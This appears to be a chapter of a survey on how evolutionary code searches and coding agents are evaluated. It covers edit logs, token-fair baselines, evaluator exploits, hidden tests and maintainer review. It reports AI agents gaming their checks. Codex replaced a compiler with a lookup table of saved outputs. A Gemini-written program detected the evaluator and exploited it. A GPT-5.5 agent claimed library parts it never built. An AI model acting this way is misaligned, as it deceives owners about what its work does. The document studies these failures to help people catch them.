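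On a task with a complete check, such as FunSearch's cap sets, there are no false accepts and no error in the score. The score is the size of the cap set, which is what the mathematician wants to know, so it is accurate even for the best of a million candidates. With a noisy but unbiased benchmark, generating more candidates still helps, provided that the owner adjusts the winning score downward or measures the winner again on hidden tests. With a flawed evaluator, the rarity of exploits limits how many candidates are useful, and the owner usually doesn't know how rare they are before the search begins.

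## What the logs of evolutionary searches show

The logs of an evolutionary search can help researchers work out how often exploits turned up and how much of the winning score was luck. Evolutionary systems can save every candidate program with its score, its parent and the prompt that produced it. After the search ends, researchers can use these records to trace where the gains came from and retest the winning program under a stricter check.

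### Frequent edits and useful edits

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) gathered the logs of 121 runs by OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve into a dataset called EvoTrace. Each run spent 100 iterations on one of 16 tasks. Six tasks were mathematical constructions, and ten came from contests held by AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, where programs earn points for good solutions to problems too hard to solve exactly. A language model compared each of about 10,500 candidates with its parent and labelled the change with one or more of nine types. Its labels exactly matched a person's on about three quarters of a sample of 200 edits.

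| Edit type | What changes | Example in the log compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Only numbers | The block size goes from 64 to 128 kilobytes |
| Local refinement | Details inside one routine | The matching step also looks at the previous line |
| Architectural change | A different method replaces a core part | Message templates replace general text matching |
| Composition | A new component joins the existing ones | A second pass compresses the timestamps |
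| Efficiency | Same output, less work | A partial sort replaces a full sort |
| Bug fix | An error disappears | The program stops losing the last block |
| Pruning | A component disappears | The second pass goes |
| Refactor | Layout but not behaviour | A helper function moves to the top of the file |
| External dependency | The program gains or loses a library | The program imports a standard compression library |

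Tuning was the most common type of edit, but three rarer types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of improvement were 1.55 times as high for architectural changes as for other edits, and 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits. The ratio for external-dependency edits was 3.58, but it is based on only 104 edits, and this was the only label that matched human labels poorly. A new library also often comes with a new method. In the paper's strongest example, an edit replaced a placeholder comment with a complete optimiser built on two new libraries, so the improvement can't be attributed to the libraries alone.

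Tuning still contributed, and edits that set a new best score involved it 1.32 times as often as edits in general. Most candidates were not ancestors of the final program. In a run of about 100 candidates, the chain of parents from the final program back to the start was typically six candidates long on the mathematical tasks and four on the AtCoder problems.

### Deleted code comes back

While sorting edits by hand, Pelleriti and colleagues noticed that edits kept restoring lines that earlier edits had removed. They measured this across all the runs and found that, in the median run, about 30 per cent of added lines matched a line that the same lineage had already deleted, usually about five iterations earlier. One search for a geometric arrangement changed a setting called the cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old line a few iterations later, then deleted and restored it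 again.

The main text describes these matches as identical character for character, but an appendix says that the 30 per cent also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. The share of exact restorations may therefore be lower. The share of matches grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Some growth is expected because deleted lines that a new line could match accumulate over a run.

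Language models seem to produce this repetition even without an archive or a selection rule. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) asked models to modify a program over 300 successive steps, using 50 different prompts. The median chain of modifications passed through only about ten different program structures, and most steps just swapped one value or variable for another. The form of the request also affects how much models repeat themselves. On one AtCoder problem, when a DeepSeek model returned lists of edits, 20 per cent of its changed lines altered numbers in code that the lineage had used before, compared with 2 per cent when it rewrote the whole program each time.

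### How much of the gain is tuning

If much of a search consists of adjusting numbers, a cheaper method might do that part. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of various runs. In each program, a language model picked up to eight numbers worth adjusting and proposed a range for each. Bayesian optimisation, a standard tuning method, then tried 24 combinations of values, choosing the first eight at random and the other sixteen based on earlier results.

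The tuned version beat the original program in 22 of the 36 cases. For 15 of the programs, the researchers also compared the tuned score with the best score from the full evolutionary run. The tuned score matched or beat the run's best in 13 of them. In the most extreme case, the full run reached 0.521 on a geometry task, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

Tuning could do this only because evolution had already produced the program. The test suggests that 24 evaluations could have replaced the later iterations on these mathematical tasks, but not the earlier ones. Two systems can also get different scores simply because one wrote programs with more adjustable numbers.

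*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It uses AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The starting code scores about 0.991. Nine methods each got 24 hours of GPU time, in three separate runs. The classical methods could adjust only 14 settings, within ranges the researchers chose.

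| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model agent (Qwen3.5-27B) | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Language model agent (Qwen3.5-27B) | All the code | 0.9814 |
| Language model agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | All the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical tuning method | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur, a hybrid (Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

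The best agent and the best classical method effectively tied, since scores varied by about 0.002 from run to run. When limited to the 14 settings, the agent did worse than random guessing because it stayed close to its starting point. In Centaur, a classical optimiser proposes every trial, and on 30 per cent of trials a language model receives the optimiser's internal state and may override the proposal. Results got much worse when Ferreira and colleagues raised that share to 80 per cent.

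This comparison covers one task with three runs per method, and the reported scores come from the same validation data that guided the search. The time limit also excluded the language models' response time. Even so, the result is reason to check what a conventional tuner achieves before crediting an evolutionary agent with a gain on this kind of problem.

### Private contest cases

The mathematical tasks in EvoTrace have exact evaluators, but an AtCoder program has to work on cases that were not used during the search. Pelleriti and colleagues took the programs that had set new public records in 30 runs and scored them on the private cases that AtCoder uses for its final rankings. The private score rose along with the public score in nine runs, fell despite a public gain in another nine, and didn't change in the remaining twelve.

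Most losses were small, but three exceeded 200 points on AtCoder's performance scale. On problem ahc024, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 points on the private cases, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. But OpenEvolve lost 1,995 points on ahc046, so the ahc024 result doesn't show that it is the safer system. Each system was run only once on each problem, and Pelleriti and colleagues found that the problem predicted overfitting better than the system did.

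The scoring rules may explain such large swings. According to *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026), which uses the same set of problems, a program that fails even one hidden case scores zero, except in the long contests. An official session also gives the search only five public cases, so a program can improve on all five and still score zero because of one unusual input. More searching doesn't reliably solve this. *SpecBench* (2026) tracked coding agents on long tasks and found that the gap between their visible and hidden scores persisted as the search went on, and grew in some settings.

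### Equal numbers of candidates are not equal compute

Researchers usually justify an evolutionary system by comparing it with independent sampling, giving each method the same number of candidates. Oved and colleagues, at IBM, checked whether that comparison is fair. They had logs from 600 runs, with 40 runs of 200 iterations for each combination of five tasks and three systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it runs). All the runs used the same small model, gpt-5-mini, and the logs recorded the tokens each call used. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and they determine most of the cost of using the model.

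Generating an evolved candidate took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and the task, while an independent sample took between 4,000 and 6,000. Evolved candidates take more because their prompts contain the parent program and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run, while an independent sample needs only the task description. On average, an evolved candidate took 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent sample, so a fair comparison would match 8,000 evolved candidates with about 46,000 independent samples. On one task, AdaEvolve used 1.9 times as many tokens per candidate as the system that used the fewest.

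After removing exploits, Oved and colleagues then compared each system with independent sampling using the same number of tokens. Of the 15 combinations of system and task, evolution led by 5 per cent or less in 11, trailed by 1 per cent in one, and led by 23 to 28 per cent in three. Those three were all on the Heilbronn problem, which involves placing a set of points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

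Comparing the methods at equal tokens instead of equal candidates changed the results less than the argument for doing so might suggest. Evolution's average lead fell from 9 per cent to 7 per cent, and the number of close results rose only from 11 to 12. The largest correction came from examining what the winning programs did.

### The scheduler that placed three transactions

One of the five tasks was to schedule database transactions. The benchmark has three workloads of 100 transactions each, and a candidate chooses the order in which to run the transactions in each workload. The score is 1,000,000 divided by one more than the finishing time, so a faster schedule scores higher. Before scoring a schedule, the evaluator checks that it is a valid ordering of the transactions it contains, but not that it contains all 100.

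Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, a companion study, describe the best program that each system found in its 40 runs.

| System | Score | Finishing time | Transactions placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's winning program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 99. It scored about five times the best result from independent sampling. OpenEvolve's winning program completed two workloads but dropped about 45 transactions from the third. It scored only 13 per cent higher than EvoX's legitimate program, so an owner would be less likely to suspect it.

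Only three of the 120 runs on this task ended with a best program that left transactions out, but this exploit was common within the runs where it appeared. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. A researcher who tried one run of each system would probably have missed the exploit, but picking the best of 40 runs makes a rare exploit far more likely to be selected.

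Oved and colleagues audited the logs by going through each run in order and re-running a candidate only if it would have beaten the best valid program so far. This took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. They applied the same rule to the independent samples and dropped the three runs whose leading programs were all exploits. AdaEvolve's advantage over sampling fell from 5.06 times to 1.02, and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX, which had come last on the benchmark, stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winners had placed every transaction, and it was now slightly ahead.

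### Other flaws in finished searches

Two of the other tasks had evaluators with similar gaps. In Cloudcast, programs must find the cheapest way to copy data between cloud regions. The simulator calculates the cost from network data that the candidate submits, so a program can deliver all the data and still falsify the price. Two of the 113 winning programs that the researchers could re-run did this. One was EvoX's best program, and removing it cut EvoX's lead from 8 to 5 per cent. The researchers had to compare the program's network data with the real network to detect the problem, because re-running the program would have produced the same false data.

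On PRISM, a task about sharing language models among servers, the top-scoring program in 22 of the 120 runs served only about 2 per cent of requests. The logs recorded the share of requests served, so the researchers could exclude these programs without re-running anything. On circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, where the evaluators check the output fully, the audit found no invalid winners in 240 runs.

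*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a different exploit on Cloudcast, in a program written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The program checked the names of the functions currently running for words such as "eval" and "sim". It then used the evaluator's code to test several plans and returned the one that scored best. The researchers found the exploit by reading the program's code. Legitimate programs in their experiments reached about 0.01, so they excluded the exploit by discarding everything that scored above 0.015. This cap would also discard a real breakthrough that scored above it.

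A perfect score should also prompt a look at the logs. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search that evolved the software around a coding model and judged each version by whether the model's code worked and resisted attack. One variant scored 100 per cent on all 30 tasks, compared with 46.7 per cent for the original, but the logs showed that its code was not secure.

Selection can also discard good work. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) followed two versions of a search that started from an instruction listing five merchants, although the current data contained thirty. Both versions found this mistake repeatedly. In one of them, the correction survived because the result on the question used to judge it also improved. A correct repair can be lost if it doesn't help on the case being scored, and the loss doesn't show in the final score.

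### Many short runs or a few long ones

A budget of 8,000 candidates can be divided into 40 runs of 200 iterations or split another way. *Evolution or Illusion?* uses the saved logs to calculate the expected best score for every combination of up to 40 runs and up to 200 iterations per run. The best split varied by system and task. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22, although scores on that task barely differ.

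The ranking of the systems also changed with the number of runs. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last when each system had one run and first when each had 40. EvoX's best program contains a false price, so an exploit may explain part of that reversal. But a smaller reversal occurred on the Heilbronn problem, where the evaluator is sound. AdaEvolve led by 3 per cent after one run, and EvoX led by 0.7 per cent after 40. Papers often rank systems on one to three runs each, which is too few to settle differences of this size.

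### Simpler searches

Many developers never test whether they need an evolutionary search. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that improve their own code or settings for recommendation and ranking. None of the 27 had been compared with random search on the same budget.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with $20 for each method on each problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. The other method has inheritance but doesn't favour high scorers. It shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so luck could have helped or hurt its results.

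How a person set up the problem mattered more than the choice of search method. On one of the nine problems, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that candidates could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482. Hints in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with its usual expert advice, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

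*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes a method that keeps inheritance but has no archive, no islands and no rule to preserve diversity. In each round, a language model writes 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well. On circle packing, a small open model reached 2.635983 after 14 rounds of 512 edits, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, where lower is better, the method reached 0.380898, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets, it fell about 4 per cent short of AlphaEvolve, and no other method in the study did clearly better.

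Beck and colleagues then tried adding features back on the Erdős problem, including several parents, deliberately diverse parents, separate populations and feedback from running the code. None produced a significant gain, and most made the results worse. This is evidence against elaborate archives, but not against evolution. Hill Sampling is still an evolutionary loop, with one parent, and on circle packing it beat a version that always edited the original program.

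All three problems allow exact checks, which suits a search with only one parent. Beck and colleagues still had to tighten the evaluator for the sets problem after candidates exploited it. If the transaction scheduler had appeared in a single-parent search, every later candidate would have been an edit of it.

### The case for evolution

The results from IBM probably understate what evolution can do with a larger budget. Oved and colleagues had 8,000 independent samples per task, which used so few tokens that the comparison had to stop when evolution had used about a fifth of its logged tokens and its scores were still rising. The last doubling of the number of independent samples improved the best score by less than 0.5 per cent on three tasks and by 1.4 per cent on Heilbronn. It improved the best score by 3.6 per cent on Cloudcast, so sampling was still finding improvements there too.

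Long chains of improvement help on some tasks. On the Heilbronn problem, moving a few points in a good arrangement can make it slightly better, and the next edit can build on that, whereas an independent sample has to find the whole arrangement at once. When Oved and colleagues repeated the two mathematical tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution again led by 17 to 26 per cent on Heilbronn and by only 1 to 7 per cent on circle packing.

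Evolution's lead also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it averaged 30 per cent across the three systems tasks and was between 53 and 59 per cent on Cloudcast, where there was almost no lead with gpt-5-mini. The audit of those runs found no scheduler that left out transactions, so that exploit doesn't explain the gains. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) likewise concludes that a model's general ability and its skill at improving programs within a search are different things.

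Percentages can also make a lead look smaller than it is. On circle packing, 4% is about 0.1 in the sum of the radii, while the leading systems compete over differences of less than 0.001. Independent sampling that falls 4% short has therefore failed if the goal is a new record.

If each candidate takes hours to evaluate or needs scarce hardware, the number of evaluations matters more than the token count. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compared methods on this basis, letting each generate up to 64 candidates per run. The candidates were programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Prompting alone gained little after the first few candidates, while all three evolutionary versions kept improving.

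### From the benchmark to deployed use

None of these studies reports deploying a winning program. A log records what the evaluator measured, usually in a simulation, so it can't show whether a scheduler can handle real traffic, whether engineers can maintain the code, or whether the savings exceed the cost of the search.

An audit also finds only the faults someone thought to look for. The check that caught the incomplete schedules would not have caught Cloudcast's false prices. Seven Cloudcast winners would not run again. A scheduler that places all 300 transactions in the benchmark may still be slow on a live database whose transactions conflict in different ways, and no one could tell that from the log.

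## What happens when passing programs face hidden tests or human review

To find faults that can't be found in a log, researchers run hidden tests on programs that passed the visible ones, as Pelleriti and colleagues did with AtCoder's private cases. Researchers also ask experienced developers to read the code.

A program can pass the visible tests and still disappoint its owner for three reasons. First, the tests may miss cases that matter. If none of the ten log files is empty, the tests won't reveal that the compressor crashes on empty files. Second, the specification may be ambiguous. For example, an instruction to restore the files exactly may or may not cover their modification dates. Third, the owner may want something that no test measures, such as code that another engineer can maintain. Adding test cases to the benchmark helps only with the first problem.

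A bad program may have beaten a better rival in selection, or a single agent may have written it with no rivals. A different selection rule helps only if there was a better program to choose.

### Program repair before language models

The clearest precedent is *automated program repair*, in which software fixes bugs in other software. GenProg, a well-known system from before language models could write code, used genetic programming to evolve patches, small changes to an existing program. It started with a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which failed. It found the code that the failing tests ran, then deleted statements there or copied in statements from elsewhere in the program. Patches that passed more tests were more likely to survive and be combined with others. The search stopped at the first patch that passed every test.

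Measuring the quality of such patches requires two independent sets of tests for the same program, which few real projects have. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) therefore used 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from homework in an introductory programming course. The instructor had written one set of tests from the assignment text. The researchers generated the other from a model solution, using a tool that looks for inputs that exercise every branch of the code.

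Researchers gave GenProg the instructor's tests and kept a set of generated tests hidden. GenProg found a passing patch for 60 per cent of the programs it tried to repair. These patches passed all the instructor's tests, but the median patch passed only 75 per cent of the hidden ones. If the original program already passed most of its tests, a patch was more likely to break hidden tests than to fix them.

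Smith and colleagues also ran TrpAutoRepair, which tries random single edits and doesn't build on earlier ones. Its median patch passed 75 per cent of the hidden tests too, so building on earlier edits didn't cause the failures. Both tools count any patch that passes the visible tests as a repair. The students also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than they did. The students could resubmit as often as they liked and saw only how many tests had passed.

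Missing cases explained part of the problem, since fuller sets of visible tests led to better patches. The origin of the tests also mattered, as patches built with the instructor's tests did much better on the generated tests than patches built with the generated tests did on the instructor's. But a later study of four repair tools, *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021), found that larger test sets helped only very slightly and that higher coverage went with slightly worse patches. Depending on the tool, between 14 and 42 per cent of patches passed every test in an independent set.

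### Patches that deleted the feature

GenProg's reputation rested on its repairs to large C programs, which are very different from homework assignments. Its developers had reported fixing 55 of 105 defects in programs such as the PHP interpreter. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the 414 published patches on the same tests that GenProg had used. Only 110 passed. Five of those were correct, and they covered two of the 105 defects.

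The 304 patches that failed had originally passed because of errors in the evaluator that GenProg could not detect. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code, and ignored the image it produced. The script that ran the PHP tests was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch could crash the script and the evaluator would record a pass.

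The other 105 wrong patches passed even when the test results were checked properly, so there were too few tests to catch them. Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting some code or leaving a function early. Typically, a feature mishandled one case and its only test was the one that exposed the fault, so removing the feature made the test pass. One libtiff patch removed a faulty overflow check and so reopened a known security hole. A patch for gzip, the compression program, left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

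Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three. GenProg's evolutionary search found passing patches for 18 and correct ones for two, so it showed no advantage over deletion on these defects.

Better tests didn't help GenProg find correct patches. When the researchers repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and repeated the searches, GenProg produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The researchers suggest that GenProg could construct few correct patches in the first place. Most of the buggy programs also failed only one test, so the score couldn't guide the search through partial improvements. Selection did little harm here because there were hardly any good patches to reject.

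Language models can write the code that GenProg could not, but some of their patches fail in a similar way. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious security flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. Some patches added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying flaw in place.

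### Features that work only one at a time

Modern agents write whole systems, so their tests have far more to cover. *SpecBench*, which the company Weco AI published in May 2026, gives agents 30 such tasks. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for the JSON data format to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel.

Tasks have an average of 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. Each visible test checks one feature, while hidden tests can check several together. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test might do all three in one query. The specification requires the features to work together, and a reference solution passes both sets of tests. The main measure is the gap, which is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one.

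Every model passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones. The gap was larger for models that do worse on MMLU, a general exam for language models, though even the strongest models had one. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, but length predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21).

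One agent's database passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. It had separate code for each feature, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code brought in from another table. This kind of failure is the most common in *SpecBench*.

The company labels the whole gap "reward hacking", which is too broad. When its researchers read a sample of the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many systems whose features didn't work together. The hidden tests are also harder than the visible ones, so a half-finished database would show a gap even if its author had never seen a test.

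To separate the effect of missing tests from that of difficulty, another experiment added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the hidden set unchanged. On the database task, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9, so the agents could do the work once tests checked for it. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. More tests help when the agent could already solve the problem but no test required it to.

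An earlier study, printed as an appendix to *SpecBench*, did the same for speed. Agents optimised 43 GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and a tree search chose among their versions by how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then used the winners in the training of complete models. In 74 per cent of cases, the kernel had become faster in isolation, but training either didn't speed up or failed. This definition is strict, since doubling the speed of a step that takes 1 per cent of training time would be lost in timing noise. But the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real one widened as the search went on, from 26 percentage points at step 10 to 58 at step 100.

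### A lookup table beats a compiler

The clearest case of harmful selection also comes from *SpecBench*. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, a compiler already on the machine, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program it received in the table and produced the saved output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

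Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Weco AI's own search tool, AIDE, picked the table instead because it scored higher. Codex wrote the cheat, but the real compiler could have been kept if AIDE had not selected programs by score.

Across all 30 tasks, selection made less difference than this case suggests. The researchers compared AIDE, which branches out from the highest-scoring version, with Autoresearch, which keeps the best version so far, and Linear, which returns the last version whatever its score. The latter two follow a single chain of revisions. With Anthropic's agent Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 points under all three methods. With Codex the gap was largest under Autoresearch, and with the open-source agent OpenCode it was largest under AIDE. So most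 of the gap seems to come from how a single agent works. Even when nothing selects among its versions, the agent is still under pressure from the tests because it can see the results while it writes.

A long project supervised by people can have the same weakness. *SpecBench* also tested one such project, a 186,000-line C compiler written by Claude Opus 4.6. Its developers had measured progress with GCC's "torture" tests, more than 900 difficult programs. The compiler passed 98 per cent of the visible tests in *SpecBench* and 83 per cent of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler ought to reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. The torture tests don't check for this, so nobody had noticed. About half the hidden tests came from the torture collection, so the 83 per cent probably overstates how well the compiler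 does on tests its developers hadn't used.

### A perfect score and an unused library

Tests can also leave out the very thing the owner asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), who work at Microsoft, asked two agents to rebuild a data table component with sorting, row selection and resizable columns. The original was written for React, a framework for building web pages, and the new version had to work in Angular, a rival framework. Both agents ran in Microsoft's GitHub Copilot command-line tool, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The researchers told them to build a library of parts that other applications could use.

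A library does nothing in a browser until an application calls it, so the 222 tests operated a small demo application that was supposed to use the library. Some agents could run these tests while they worked and see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. Under the definition used so far, the tests were visible to those agents, although Ma and colleagues call them hidden.

The researchers ran each agent three times under each of three conditions. They then checked whether four parts of the library (selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) existed and whether the demo used them.

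| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with missing or unused parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, as "a development aid, not as the goal" | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, as "a development aid, not as the goal" | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without that warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
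| Yes, without that warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

In the seven defective runs, the agent had written the working code directly into the demo. The library either lacked this code or contained a copy that nothing called. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the library's code with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, whereas the same change broke 12 of the 29 in a Claude run whose demo used its library. Another GPT-5.5 run had no library, only a demo with a single 1,758-line file, yet the agent listed the parts of the library as implemented in its closing message.

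The specification was clear on this point, and a proper library would have passed every test. The tests measured how the demo behaved, but none checked that the behaviour came from the library. Unlike most qualities that tests leave out, this one would have been easy to check automatically.

No run had rivals, so selection can't have caused the defects. Access to the test results is a better explanation. All six runs without it produced real libraries, and so did the GPT-5.5 run that scored 161, which had access but never ran the tests. With only three runs in each row, the study shows that this can happen but not how often.

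A contest would have made matters worse, because every agent without access to the tests would have lost to every agent that used them. Four of the eight runs with perfect scores had defective libraries, so an owner choosing among those eight would have had an even chance of getting a bad one.

Even the sound libraries were less complete when Claude had the tests. In all three runs without them, it packaged its library for publication and wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own. It did neither in its six runs with the tests.

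### What maintainers reject

A human reviewer can object to things that nobody thought to test. In open-source projects, maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change, known as a pull request or PR. The most careful comparison of their judgement with automatic tests is *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, in which an agent's patch counts as resolving an issue if it passes the tests.

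Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68 per cent. Reviewers apparently often disagree about what code is acceptable, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 68 per cent. After this correction, maintainers would still not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the corrected merge rate was 24 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the tests. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and 43 for pytest, a testing tool.

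The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches didn't resolve the issue, some resolved it but broke something else in the project, and some had poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Tests that covered the missing cases could in principle have caught the first two problems. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would have failed the tests with the older model now failed only on quality. GPT-5 did worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

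Each model had one attempt at each issue, so there was no selection among competing patches. The models also had no chance to respond to a reviewer, as a human contributor normally would, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches. It suggests that better instructions might fix many of the quality problems.

The models in METR's study are now more than a year old. *FrontierCode* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, reports less directly on a newer model. It describes a benchmark in which the AI company Cognition scores patches against criteria written by more than 20 maintainers. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, met the standard on 13.4 per cent of the hardest tasks. Because this figure covers only the hardest tasks, it doesn't show that models have got worse since METR's study.

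Developers don't always explain their decisions, so their reasons are hard to count outside an experiment. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined the discussions of fixes that developers had rejected. Poor implementation was the second most important of the four themes it identified, but the study found no clear reason for the rejection of 151 fixes.

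### When the specification leaves room for disagreement

Some disagreement between tests and reviewers comes from the task description. The people who wrote the issues in SWE-bench were talking to colleagues and could settle details in later messages. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the issue text, the merged code and the tests therefore don't always match. The tests were written to check one particular fix and can reject an equally good alternative.

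Ambiguity can thus make an agent look worse than it is, whereas missing cases only make it look better. Ambiguity probably had little effect in METR's study, where maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

It can also be hard to say whether a passing patch is wrong. Ma and colleagues cite a study by Wang, Pradel and Liu in which 29.6 per cent of test-passing patches on SWE-bench behaved differently from the human fix. Some of these patches must be wrong, but if the issue doesn't say how to handle an unusual case, two programs can do so differently and both be acceptable. An extra test would settle the matter only once the owner decided which behaviour to require.

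### Reviewers miss faults too

Human review is also an imperfect standard, partly because reviewers can be prejudiced against AI-written code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers rated how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation after it had passed the automatic checks. They were less willing if AI had written it, for all eight kinds of change in the survey. For code reorganisation, 146 people rated the AI version lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. Some of this caution may be justified, but it is a good reason to hide the author's identity from reviewers, as METR did.

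Reviewers also accept changes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that agents wrote to make programs faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the promised improvement on the main workload, and nine had no significant effect or made the program slower. Many came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was not evidence of a speed-up. Reviewers who can judge whether code is tidy by reading it still have to run it to find out whether it is fast.

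Some faults are found only after a merge. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work as for people's. This doesn't prove that agents make more mistakes on the same job, because people may give them different jobs. In about 70 per cent of cases, the later fix came from the same agent that had written the original change.

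## How often agents cheat when a score is at stake

An agent must produce an exploit before selection can spread it. Codex did this when it submitted a table of saved outputs instead of a compiler. Some exploits come from ordinary bugs, but most research on cheating concerns agents that can read files, run code and see their scores. Published rates of cheating range from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers set up the task.

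### Tests that an honest program must fail

It is often hard to tell a cheat from a clever solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by giving agents tasks that no honest program could pass. They had a language model change the tests for problems from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions, so that the tests contradicted the written specification. In one problem, the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A second version of each task keeps the original test alongside the altered one, so a program would have to give two different answers to the same question to pass.

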